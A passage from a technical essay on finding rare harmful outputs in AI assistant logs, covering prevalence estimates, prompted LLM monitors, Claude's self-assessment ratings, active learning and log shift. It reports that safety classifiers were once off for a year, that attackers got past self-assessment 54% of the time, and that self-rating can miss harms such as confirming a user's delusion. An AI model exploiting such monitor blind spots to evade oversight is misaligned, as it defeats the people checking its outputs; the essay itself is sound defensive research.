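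These errors are small compared with the fivefold differences that are plausible for a rare harm. With rare positives, overestimates also become the greater danger. For the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the estimated loss on negatives is:

| Assumed prevalence (true value 0.1%) | Estimated false positives per million |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,800 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 |
| 1% | 1,890 |
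| 2% | 0 |

Underestimating the prevalence of harm hardly matters, because there are few positives to subtract. A large overestimate hides most of the false positives, so training does little to remove them. Dorigatti and colleagues report that pretraining made their method very robust to severe errors in the assumed prevalence, but their rarest positives were about 80 times as common as a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%.

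Elkan and Noto's correction uses c instead of the prevalence. If the estimate of c is half the true value, every probability doubles and some exceed 1, but the ranking stays the same. Learning from two unlabelled sets is more sensitive to a wrong estimate. In the phrase example, doubling the assumed share of positives in flagged traffic lowers the phrase's estimated rate among positives from 80% to 42%. Halving the share gives 155%, which is impossible, so that error can at least be noticed.

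ProbTagging and BaggingPU don't use the prevalence. For methods that do, a developer can train with several plausible values, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5%, and compare the thousand highest-scoring transcripts from each. If the lists are nearly the same, the experts can start reading without a better estimate.

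## Can a language model label the logs instead?

Developers use self-training because experts cannot read a whole log. A capable language model can, so a developer could put the experts' definition of a harm into a prompt, have the model label every transcript, and avoid self-training and the drift it causes. This was hardly an option when FixMatch and CReST appeared in 2020 and 2021, but it is now a serious objection to using them. The strength of the objection depends on how much the labelling costs, how closely the model agrees with the experts, and how many harmless transcripts it flags.

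### What it costs to read everything

Suppose transcripts average 5,000 tokens and a language model costs $1 per million tokens it reads, a price made up for illustration. Reading a million transcripts would then cost $5,000, while a thousand expert labels, at five minutes each and $100 an hour, would cost about $8,300. For a single search of a log, the language model would be cheaper than the labelled set it replaces. But continuous monitoring could be expensive, since reading a trillion tokens would cost $1 million.

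The form of the prompt also affects the cost. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) covers monitors that score an assistant's messages one at a time. Its simplest prompt gives the model one message and asks for two or three sentences of reasoning and a 1-to-10 rating of how harmful the assistant's action is. Other prompts give the model the whole conversation up to that point. They also include an instruction that a search for harmful outputs needs, which is to judge what the assistant did rather than what the user requested.

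Rating every message with its full history takes a lot of computation. In a forty-turn conversation, the model would process 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 turns instead of 40, unless the system stored its earlier computations. A developer who only wants to know whether a transcript contains the harm can ask the model once, at the end.

### Agreement with the experts

A prompt can contain only what the experts can put into words. Even the clinicians in OpenAI's review often disagreed with each other, and a one-paragraph definition will leave out part of what each of them looks for. The developer therefore has to revise the prompt against real cases, much as Chew and colleagues revised their keyword query. Anthropic did something similar when it let outside researchers study Claude conversations through its Anthropic Insights tool. Each project's questions were revised over a few rounds, and the researchers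 tried them on WildChat, a public collection of chats, before using any Claude user data.

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic also advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts. Developers can do this with a balanced initial subset. If the model flags 45 of 50 expert-labelled positives, its recall on similar positives is probably between 78% and 97%. The 50 negatives are much less informative. Even if the model flags none of them, its false-positive rate could be nearly 6%, which would mean about 58,000 false alarms in the million-transcript log.

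The log itself gives a much tighter limit on the false-positive rate. Every false positive is a flag, so if the model flags 0.2% of all transcripts, its false-positive rate cannot be noticeably higher than 0.2%. A developer can measure the share flagged by running the model over the log once, without any labels. Recall has no similar shortcut because it depends on harmful transcripts that the model did not flag.

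### False positives and a second reading

A prompted model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has the same 8% precision as any other classifier with those rates. But a developer can then check the flagged transcripts more slowly and carefully. Suppose a stronger model rereads the 10,890 flagged transcripts, confirms 95% of the positives and rejects 95% of the negatives. That leaves 855 positives and about 500 negatives, a precision of 63%, and the second reading covers only about 1% of the log.

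The assumption that the second model rejects 95% of the negatives may be too optimistic. One language model has already misclassified all of them, and a related model may make the same mistakes. If it rejected only half, precision would be 15%. Experts can estimate the actual precision by labelling about a hundred of the transcripts that both models flag.

### Searching 133 million contractor exchanges

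Anthropic has searched a very large log this way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off recording of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts.

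Claude Sonnet 5, prompted to flag harmful biological content, checked every human turn from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these, and red-teaming exercises had produced another 378. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

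Reading those 92 transcripts at five minutes each would take less than eight hours. The model flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges, so its false-positive rate per exchange was at most 0.0009%. The rate per transcript would be higher because a transcript can contain many exchanges, but with ten exchanges in each it would still be below 0.01%. A prompted model can evidently be selective enough for logs where harm is very rare, at least when the harm is as distinctive as dangerous biology.

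However, Anthropic needed more than the model's flags to reduce the log to 62 transcripts. It set aside 95% of the flags because it knew who had produced each transcript, which a developer searching ordinary user traffic does not know. Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts also risked missing real misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors during this period, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If a random 30 of the 378 transcripts contain no misuse, up to 34 of the 378 could still contain some, at 95% confidence.

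The Next Web gives no estimate of how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could have estimated this from the red-teaming exercises by counting how many of the known attempts to obtain dangerous biological content the model flagged. The model might still miss a larger share of attempts by someone trying to avoid notice than of attempts by red-teamers.

Reading only the human turns made sense for finding malicious contractors. If used to find harmful outputs, the same search would miss those that followed innocent requests, such as replies that confirm a user's delusion, and would flag dangerous requests that the assistant had refused.

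### Claude's ratings of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment system, which news outlets reported in October 2026, labels conversations as they happen. After Claude replies, it receives a hidden instruction to rate the conversation. Business Today reports that the rating can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. The system has run since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic. It flags conversations for later investigation and does not block anything.

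The ratings take little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports that each check uses about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% more computing, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. This saving is available only right after a reply. A developer who searches stored logs must have the model process each conversation again.

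On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not recall against expert labels. If the expensive classifier finds 80% of the harm that experts would find, self-assessment's recall would be 62% if it caught none of the remaining 20%, and 82% if it caught all of it.

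The 1% false-positive rate matters more when harmful conversations are rare. If the expensive classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others, so about 7% of its flags would match the expensive classifier's. Some of the 9,990 might be harmful conversations that the expensive classifier missed, but even if 250 were, precision would rise only to just under 10%. That precision is acceptable for choosing what people or a stronger model should read next, which is how Anthropic uses the system.

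Flags can also cluster by customer. Prothom Alo reports that in August the system identified more than 100,000 cases related to child sexual exploitation from a single customer. In a case like that, grouping flags by account before anyone reads them would save a lot of time and stop one customer's conversations from dominating a training set.

Self-assessment may detect unfamiliar harms better than self-training does. In one test, researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the system's training data, and it still detected 90% of those threats. A classifier that starts from 50 expert-labelled positives has much less general knowledge, so it can narrow to the kinds of harm it already detects. Deliberate evasion is harder to handle. ABP Live, an Indian news site, reports that attackers got past self-assessment 54% of the time in an internal cybersecurity test with no other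 safeguard active.

The harms in these reports are all misuse by users. Harmful outputs are harder for a model to identify when it rates its own conversations. If Claude confirms a delusion because it did not recognise it as one, it will probably rate the conversation as safe for the same reason. A different model, or a classifier trained on expert labels, is less likely to share that mistake.

### Training a classifier on a language model's labels

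A developer can use a language model to train a classifier rather than choosing between them. The language model labels a large sample of the log, and a small classifier learns from those labels and then runs at a fraction of the cost. The language model's labels replace the pseudo-labels that a weak first classifier would assign in self-training. But a classifier trained only to reproduce these labels would also reproduce their errors, so two methods use expert labels to decide how much to trust each label.

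VerifyMatch (Park and Caragea, 2024) trains a verifier network to check the language model's labels. According to *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, it treats a label as suspect when the verifier gives it a low probability, then uses mixup to blend that label's text with human-labelled text. Labels with high verifier confidence enter training unchanged.

The same paper objects that VerifyMatch relies on one network's confidence at one moment in training. Its own method, LG-CoTrain, uses two classifiers and the whole history of their predictions:

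1. A language model labels every unlabelled text.
2. Two small classifiers train on different halves of the expert labels. On each pass, both record the probability they give to the language model's label for every text.
3. For each text, the average of these probabilities is a classifier's confidence, c, and their standard deviation is its variability, v.
4. Both classifiers start afresh and train on all of the language model's labels. Classifier A weights each text by c − v, using B's record, and classifier B weights it by c + v, using A's. The weights change after every pass.
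5. Each classifier trains once more on its half of the expert labels, and the final prediction averages the two.

A label gets a high weight in both classifiers' training if both consistently support it, and a low weight if both consistently reject it. The two weights differ for ambiguous texts. For example, a text with a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.1 in A's training and 0.9 in B's. This keeps the classifiers from becoming copies of each other, which would make their checks on one another useless.

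LG-CoTrain had the best result on four of five collections of reviews, news articles and questions, and ranked first among 14 methods overall. Its mean error rate was 1.56% lower than the next best method's. On four of the five collections, it also beat the language models that had supplied its labels. The most useful labels came from Phi-3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, which was given an instruction but no examples. A small classifier can therefore outperform the language model that supplied its labels, as Asano and colleagues also found on roughly balanced tasks.

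The paper reports that LG-CoTrain was also effective on imbalanced data, in a test with an imbalance ratio of 10. With two classes, that ratio means one text in 11 is positive, which is about 90 times the prevalence in the million-transcript log.

At much lower prevalence, the weights would have to correct for a much larger share of wrong "harmful" labels. Suppose a language model labels that log with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, giving 900 correct "harmful" labels and 9,990 wrong ones. Suppose also that the small classifiers support the correct labels with an average confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones with 0.3, and that variability is 0.1 throughout.

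| | Weight of correct "harmful" labels | Weight of wrong "harmful" labels | Correct share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| Classifier A (c − v) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 24% |
| Classifier B (c + v) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 17% |

The weighting doubles or triples the correct share of the "harmful" training signal, but most of that signal is still wrong. LG-CoTrain cannot remove the remaining errors because it never discards a label. The small classifiers might also support the wrong labels more than this example assumes, since training them on a balanced subset would make their harm scores too high for the log. A developer would do better to remove most of the false positives with a second reading before training starts.

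The expert labels offer some protection against the opposite error, where the language model labels subtle harmful cases as harmless. The small classifiers may give these transcripts a low probability of being harmless, so the wrong labels would count for less. This requires the first expert-labelled set to include cases of that kind.

### Learning from its own reasoning

A language model often classifies better when it reasons before answering, but reasoning about every transcript is slow and expensive. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) tried to get the same benefit in immediate answers, without true labels. The model labelled a dataset after reasoning about each example. They then trained it to give the same labels immediately, as a single token, and had the improved model reason through the dataset again.

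Training on immediate answers also improved the answers the model gave after reasoning, so each round started from better labels. Performance rose in each of the five rounds and came close to that of a model trained on the true labels.

This is a form of self-training. In standard self-training, a classifier learns from its own confident predictions, which risks confirmation bias. Here the labels come from a slower, more accurate procedure than the one being trained, so they contain information that the immediate answers lack. However, reasoning will not correct a misunderstanding of the experts' definition, and repeated training could make that misunderstanding harder to correct.

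Martin and Roger used purpose-built datasets of at most 50,000 examples, not samples of ordinary traffic. Class balance matters a great deal for a loop like this. A random sample of 50,000 transcripts from the example log would contain 50 positives. If the model's reasoning had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the first round would train on 45 correct "harmful" labels and about 500 wrong ones.

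### Labels without experts when one class is rare

Unsupervised elicitation methods try to extract what a language model has already learned, without giving it any labels for the task. Researchers usually test these methods on balanced data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the data are not balanced.

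Canavan and colleagues ran their main experiment on imbalance with GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution written by language models. The researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. Each method then had to score new solutions so that correct ones ranked above incorrect ones. The methods could not use the true share of correct solutions, just as a developer does not know the prevalence of harm. All of them used Llama 3.1 8B, which had to judge each solution without reasoning first.

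| Method | How it reaches a score |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for a positive and a negative answer |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Labels examples, uses them in prompts to label more, and repeats |
| PCA probe | Finds the direction in which the model's activations vary most |
| CCS probe | Finds a direction that gives "yes" and "no" versions of a claim confident, opposite scores |
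| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from labelled examples of an easier task, comparing numbers |

For comparison, they also gave some prompts and probes the true labels.

A simplified calculation shows why the PCA and CCS probes need a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. For each solution, they take the activations for a prompt ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Suppose that correctness contributes +1 to the "Yes" activation of a correct solution and −1 to that of an incorrect one. If a share ρ of the solutions is correct, this contribution has mean 2ρ − 1 and variance 4ρ(1 − ρ).

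| Share correct | Correct solutions after subtraction | Incorrect solutions after subtraction | Variance due to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | +0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% | +0.002 | −1.998 | 0.004 |

A PCA probe finds the direction with the most variation. When 99.9% of the solutions are correct, almost any other feature, such as solution length, would vary more than correctness. The CCS probe has a similar problem because it favours confident scores, which are far from zero. Scoring by correctness would leave almost all the solutions close to zero.

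Bootstrapped prompting depends on which examples are in the prompt. If 0.1% of the outputs in a log are harmful, a prompt with 20 random examples has a 2% chance of containing a harmful one. Zero-shot prompting uses no training examples, so imbalance in the training set cannot affect it.

Canavan and colleagues found that no technique they tested performed reliably well on imbalance, distracting features, or questions without a definite answer. Averaging several methods, or combining unsupervised methods with training on easier tasks, helped only partly. They also studied imbalance on a computer-security dataset in which most or all of the training examples could be harmless.

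The unsupervised probes even had some help that a developer without labels would lack. A probe finds a direction but not which end of it means "correct", so Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher AUC, which requires true labels. A few dozen expert labels would be enough to choose the end. They would also let a developer weight the classes, which earlier researchers had shown to work against imbalance in supervised training.

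### Choosing between a prompt and a classifier

For a single search of a log, a developer should start with a prompted model. It needs no positive examples, and it can find kinds of harm that a keyword search would have left out of the first labelled set. Experts then test the prompt, read the transcripts the model flags, and run a separate check on those it does not flag.

A trained classifier becomes worthwhile when the same search has to run continuously. If a small classifier costs 2 cents per million tokens, each further million transcripts would cost $100, compared with $5,000 for the language model. After roughly one million more transcripts, the savings would cover the $5,000 spent on labelling the training data with the language model.

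Live blocking also favours small classifiers, because a user is waiting for the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes using smaller AI systems to detect biology tasks and harmful outputs, although the company also has Claude rate conversations. Anthropic expected the smaller systems to obstruct many legitimate biology users, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

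The other reason to train a classifier applies if the prompt does not work. If recall on the expert-labelled positives stays low after several revisions, the experts are probably using distinctions they have not managed to put into words. A classifier may be able to learn these from examples. Self-training could then extend the experts' labels to the rest of the log, provided most of its pseudo-positives were correct.

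If the prompt works reasonably well but is too expensive to run on everything, it makes sense to use the language model and a small classifier together. The language model screens a large sample, a second reading removes most of the false positives, and the classifier trains on the result together with the expert labels. Transcripts on which the classifier and the language model disagree are good candidates for the experts to read, since at least one must be wrong.

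## When should experts label more transcripts?

Self-training reuses a classifier's own predictions, so it adds no new information about what experts would call harmful. If an expert reads a transcript that the classifier wrongly flagged, they will label it harmless, and the next classifier can learn from the correction.

Active learning is a way of choosing which transcripts the experts read next. The developer trains a classifier on the labels so far, uses it to select a batch of unlabelled transcripts, asks experts to label the batch, and retrains. The developer repeats these steps until the labelling budget runs out. Active learning can be combined with self-training, so that experts label a few hundred transcripts and the classifier pseudo-labels many more.

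Extra expert labels helped far more than unlabelled data in Dinută and colleagues' tests on model responses. But when harm is rare, the benefit depends heavily on which transcripts the experts read.

### Choosing what to read next

**Uncertainty.** The most common method selects transcripts that the classifier finds hardest to classify. If a transcript has probability p of being harmful, an expert's label provides on average

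−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.24 bits at 96% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. The calculation is only as good as the probabilities. If all the known positives are about spying, the classifier may give a harmful conversation about secret messages a probability of 0.1%. An expert's label would then be very useful, but uncertainty selection would pass the transcript over.

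A balanced initial subset also makes the scores much too high for a log in which harm is rare. Uncertainty selection usually picks transcripts with scores near 0.5, so unless the developer corrects the scores first, the batch would contain no more harm than a random one.

Discriminative active learning selects transcripts that differ from those already labelled. It trains a second classifier, called the discriminator, to tell labelled transcripts from unlabelled ones, and experts read the transcripts that the discriminator most confidently identifies as unlabelled. If the labelled positives are all about spying, a conversation about secret messages can be selected whatever its harm score. A recipe can also be selected if the labelled set contains no recipes, so this method may use many labels on harmless material.

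Experts can read the transcripts that the classifier scores as most likely to be harmful. They find many more positives this way than by reading at random, and they can catch wrong pseudo-positives before the classifier trains on them. However, high-scoring transcripts mostly contain kinds of harm that the classifier already detects.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on undesired content describes a system that scored a random sample of production traffic with the current model, then chose items for labelling in three ways: at random, from those above a score threshold, and from those with scores near 0.5. The random items kept part of the training data representative of real traffic. None of the three methods favoured items unlike the labelled set, so harm that the model confidently missed could enter the training data only through the random items, and very few of those are positives when harm is rare.

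### Can active learning find what the first set missed?

*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tests whether active learning can correct a biased first set. In the paper's example, searching for news about contraception with the seemingly precise keyword "birth control" finds coverage that leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

The harder task was to find hate speech against religious groups in social media comments. Such comments made up 1.34% of the training data (424 of 31,587). The biased first set had 50 hateful comments, all targeting Muslims, and 50 random comments from outside the target class. It included no hate speech against seven other groups, including Jews, Christians and atheists.

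The easier task used news articles. The target class was World and Sports articles, and the researchers removed enough of them that the class made up 1% of the data. All 50 positives in the first set were World articles, so Sports was the omitted subgroup.

On both tasks, each method selected 100 documents for labelling in each of ten rounds, for a total of 1,100 labels including the first set. After each round, the researchers retrained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, with class weights. The table shows test results averaged over 25 runs of each method, with separate recall for the omitted subgroups and the subgroup in the first set.

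| Method | What it selects | News: recall, omitted | News: F1 | Hate speech: recall, omitted | Hate speech: recall, included | Hate speech: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any document | 56% | 0.41 | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least confidence | Scores nearest 0.5 | 90% | 0.73 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| BALD | Predictions that vary most when parts of the network are switched off | 87% | 0.68 | 9% | 23% | 0.10 |
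| Core-Set | Documents farthest from any labelled one | 90% | 0.69 | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| BADGE | Uncertain documents that differ from each other | 91% | 0.71 | 10% | 22% | 0.12 |
| CAL | Predictions unlike those for similar labelled documents | 86% | 0.70 | 14% | 20% | 0.12 |
| Discriminative | Documents least like the labelled set | 91% | 0.63 | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |
| Discriminative, balanced v1 | The same, with half from each predicted class | 91% | 0.67 | 37% | 34% | 0.18 |
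| Discriminative, balanced v2 | The same, from equal pools of each predicted class | 90% | 0.72 | 12% | 29% | 0.14 |

On news, every active learning method recovered most of the omitted Sports articles, and least-confidence uncertainty selection had the highest F1. On hate speech, least-confidence selection found only 2% of the omitted subgroups, compared with 17% for random sampling and 55% for discriminative active learning. Discriminative active learning's F1 was not significantly below the best.

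F1 shows little of this difference. Random sampling scored 0.13 and the discriminative method scored 0.16, although one found three times as much of the omitted hate speech as the other. A developer who compared only F1 could easily choose a classifier that misses whole kinds of harm.

None of the hate speech classifiers would be precise enough to use alone, since precision stayed below 20% for every method. For the discriminative method, the average F1 and recall imply a precision of roughly 10% and a false-positive rate of about 7%. In a log where 0.1% of transcripts are positive, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision below 1%.

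### Why the results differed

Silcock and Löwe suggest that the news classifier could already learn about Sports from the first few labelled articles. When it assigned an unlabelled document to the target class, it was right 50% to 60% of the time. The hate speech classifier was right only about 10% of the time, so its scores were little help in choosing what people should label. The researchers caution that two datasets are too few to establish the cause.

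The paper attributes the failure of uncertainty selection to the classifier's confidence. A classifier trained on hate speech against Muslims may confidently treat hate speech against other groups as harmless, so uncertainty selection rarely picks it. The documents each method selected support this explanation. The omitted subgroups made up 64% of the hate speech available for selection, but only 39% of the hate speech that least confidence selected. They made up 93% of the hate speech that the discriminative method selected.

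But this can't be the whole explanation. Least confidence selected 69 hateful comments in total, so about 27 came from the omitted subgroups. A thousand random comments would contain only about eight, yet random sampling produced a classifier with much higher recall on those subgroups. Least confidence also led to low recall on hate speech against Muslims. Even when the first set covered all the groups, the resulting classifier found only 5% of the hate speech in the test data.

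Uncertainty selection therefore seems to have produced a classifier that flagged very little hate speech of any kind. Uncertainty selection may have done this by filling the labelled set with harmless comments that closely resembled hate speech, which would have lowered the scores of real cases. The experiment measured recall at the classifier's standard cut-off, so a lower cut-off might have caught some of these cases.

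It is also unclear why the discriminative method did so much better than Core-Set. Both select documents far from the labelled set without using predicted probabilities, but Core-Set recovered no more of the omitted subgroups than random sampling did. A developer should therefore test a particular method rather than assume that any method that selects documents this way will work.

### What has changed in the log?

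Even a good labelled set can become outdated when the logs change after training (log shift). Logs shift when developers update their models, new users arrive, or people find new uses for the assistant, and different changes require different labels.

**Prevalence.** If harmful outputs become three times as common but look the same as before, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate keeps both rates, and its precision rises from 8% to 21%. It still ranks transcripts as well as before, so the developer needs a new prevalence estimate and perhaps a new threshold, but no new training examples.

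Harmful outputs can change in appearance. A new model might stop writing "CONFIRMED" and instead encourage a delusion by asking sympathetic questions about it. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 positives in the log take this new form, and the classifier catches only 20% of those 500. It now finds 550 positives instead of 900, and the number of flagged transcripts falls from 10,890 to 10,540.

The number of flags would fall by the same amount if the old kind of harm had become about 40% rarer. The developer can't tell from the flagged share alone whether the model has become safer or the classifier has become worse. To find out, experts have to read transcripts that the classifier did not flag.

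Experts may also change their definition of harm. Based on Anthropic's figures, counting moderate as well as severe reality distortion potential would raise prevalence from 0.08% to about 0.49% without any change in the conversations.

If the definition of harmful output widens, the old positives are still positive, but some of the old negatives are now wrong, so experts should reread the negatives closest to the old boundary. If the definition narrows, they should reread the positives instead. They should do this before self-training continues, because it would otherwise spread the outdated labels to unlabelled transcripts.

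### Evidence from changing malware

Malware changes constantly, so research on detecting it provides evidence about labelling over time. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 300,000 new Android malware samples appear each month, while an analyst can review about 80 a day.

CITADEL combines FixMatch with active learning. It represents each app as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. It makes the altered copies that FixMatch needs by flipping about 1% of the features for the light version and 5% for the heavy one. Every month, analysts label 50 to 400 apps, and the system retrains on these labels and on pseudo-labels for other apps.

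CITADEL selects apps using three quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the gap between the two class probabilities (M), the distance to the nearest labelled app (D), and the probability of the more likely class (C). Its selection score is

(1 − M) + D + (1 − C).

With only two classes, the gap is 2p − 1, where p is the higher probability, so M and C become identical after rescaling. The score is therefore D + 2(1 − C), which counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

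Haque and colleagues compared ways of selecting 400 apps a month on three datasets. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Selection of new labels | LAMDA | APIGraph | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels and no retraining | 30.9 | 67.2 | 26.2 |
| Random | 36.1 | 79.9 | 27.8 |
| Smallest gap between class probabilities | 75.7 | 92.3 | 42.7 |
| Greatest distance from labelled apps | 75.3 | 92.1 | 43.1 |
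| Combined score | 77.0 | 93.0 | 44.6 |

On LAMDA, which covers more than a decade of apps, labelling selected apps raised F1 by about 40 points more than labelling the same number of random apps. Selecting by both uncertainty and distance worked little better than selecting by either alone. The first row doesn't show what self-training could have achieved by itself, because that classifier never retrained on later apps. A version retrained every month on pseudo-labels alone would have tested this.

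Uncertainty selection worked much better here than on hate speech, probably because the classifier was far stronger at the start. Haque and colleagues began with labels for 40% of the first year's data, or about 34,600 apps in LAMDA. Malware also made up 37% of that dataset and roughly a tenth of the other two. This fits Silcock and Löwe's suggestion that the choice of method matters most when the classifier is poor.

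A small number of labels each month gave most of the benefit. With the full CITADEL method, 50 labels a month gave an F1 of 70.9% on the LAMDA dataset, and 400 gave 77.7%. On the Chen-AZ dataset, the same increase raised F1 from 72.7% to 82.7%.

The prevalence of malware in LAMDA also changed greatly, from 14.5% of apps in 2023 to 0.05% in 2025, which is rarer than harm in the million-transcript log. However, the published scores are averages over all the test months, so they are weak evidence of performance when malware was that rare.

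### Nearest or farthest?

In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) also asked analysts to label some new samples each month. They warn that a malware classifier can poison its later training by labelling its own new samples.

The SEED paper first considered selecting the samples farthest from those already labelled. On data with known labels, most of these samples were harmless software, and training on them made the classifier more biased towards the harmless class. The paper attributes this to harmless programs changing over time and outnumbering malware. SEED therefore takes half of each batch from the samples nearest to known malware and half from those nearest to known harmless software.

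Selecting documents unlike the labelled set worked best on the hate speech task, which seems to contradict this result. But on the news task, the discriminative method also selected only 83 positives, compared with 219 for least confidence. Selecting unfamiliar documents helps when they are often positive. In a log where 999 in 1,000 transcripts are harmless, most unfamiliar transcripts will be harmless ones about unfamiliar topics.

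A possible compromise is to look for unfamiliar transcripts among those with fairly high harm scores. Silcock and Löwe's balanced versions similarly drew some documents from those the classifier predicted to be positive. The first balanced version had the highest F1 on hate speech but recovered 37% of the omitted subgroups rather than 55%. Restricting the search to high scores can exclude harmful transcripts that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

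Amalapuram and colleagues also found that more labels sometimes brought little improvement. When they went from 50 to 250 labels a month, the area under the precision-recall curve for malware, averaged over time, rose from 0.793 to 0.810 on a collection of Windows programs and from 0.915 to 0.944 on APIGraph.

Label accuracy mattered much more. In a test on APIGraph, the score was 0.843 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.359 with 40% flipped. The researchers then simulated labels becoming reliable after a delay, as malware labels often do when more security companies examine a sample. Retraining after one month raised the 0.359 score to 0.893. This is a good reason to have a second expert check doubtful transcript labels before collecting many more.

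*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of toxic comments, proposes a broader alarm for log shift. The method tracks changes in the text as a whole, in attacks on particular groups and in the classifier's errors, then retrains the classifier on difficult recent examples. The idea is reasonable, but the published comparison with random retraining is unreliable. The proportion of toxic comments in a test set can be calculated by dividing the share of all comments that are missed toxic ones by the share of toxic comments that are missed. The result should be the same for every method tested on that set, but for one dataset the figures imply 50% for the proposed method and 33% for random retraining. The method also chose its training examples using their true labels, which a developer would not have until experts had read those examples.

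### From comments and malware to transcripts

The hate speech experiment is the closest match to the developer's problem. It started with 50 positives from one part of the target class and tested whether later labelling found the rest. But its positives were more than ten times as common as a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%. The discriminative method found 101 positives among 1,000 selected comments, about eight and a half times the rate in the pool. With the same enrichment, 1,000 transcripts selected from the million-transcript log would include only eight or nine positives.

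Transcripts are also much longer than the texts in this experiment, which Silcock and Löwe cut to 100 tokens. A method that measures difference may mainly detect new topics rather than new kinds of harm. The developer could reduce this problem by comparing transcripts using the classifier's representation, which training has adjusted to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, though that adjustment may be weak with 50 positives.

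Malware experiments show that classifiers need updating and that which examples are labelled can matter more than how many. The experiments are less useful for deciding which transcripts to label, because their datasets contained far more positives, and their classifiers started with far more labels, than we would have for rare harmful outputs. They also don't test what happens when the definition of harm changes. SEED explicitly assumes that the definitions of harmless and malicious stay fixed.

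Uncertainty selection tends to send experts borderline transcripts, which are probably also the ones clinicians disagree on most. A single label on such a transcript may reflect one expert's preference rather than a shared definition. Having two experts label each of 50 borderline transcripts could therefore be more useful than collecting one label on each of 100.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose experts can label 500 transcripts a month, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each. The developer has to divide these labels among searching for missed harms, correcting pseudo-labels and auditing a random sample. None of these studies tested a split, so the one proposed here is a judgement based on the calculations below.

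Correcting the classifier requires a minimum number of expert labels, which doesn't depend on the size of the log. If experts read 100 random pseudo-positives and 90 are correct, the true precision is probably between 83% and 94%, whether the log contains one million transcripts or a hundred million. If precision is too low, the developer should raise the threshold before the next round and have experts read more pseudo-positives near it. Experts should also read some transcripts that have recently stopped being pseudo-positives, to check whether the classifier is recognising fewer kinds of harmful output.

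Exploration should get the largest share of labels at first. For example, 100 transcripts per million endorse imaginary discoveries, and the first labelled set contains none of them. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have a 3% chance of containing one. In the hate speech experiment, the discriminative method found omitted subgroups at about 12 times their rate in the pool. With the same enrichment, 300 labels would have a 31% chance of finding an imaginary discovery, and five months of labels would have an 84% chance. These figures are optimistic for a harm this rare, so the developer should use more than one search method. About half of the exploration labels could go to transcripts unlike the labelled set, and the rest to user reports and to transcripts that a prompted language model flags but the classifier does not.

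The random audit is the only part that doesn't use a model to pick transcripts that look harmful or unusual. A monthly sample of 100 is too small to measure recall, and finding no positives in it would only rule out a prevalence above about 3%. But the samples add up over time and can reveal a large change that the other methods miss. The developer should keep them out of training so that they remain a fair test. Measuring missed harms precisely requires a larger audit with its own budget.

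| Situation | Exploration | Correction | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds after a keyword search | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Many pseudo-positives are wrong | 150 | 250 | 100 |
| Several months without a new kind of harm | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| A new model or product has just launched | 250 | 100 | 150 |

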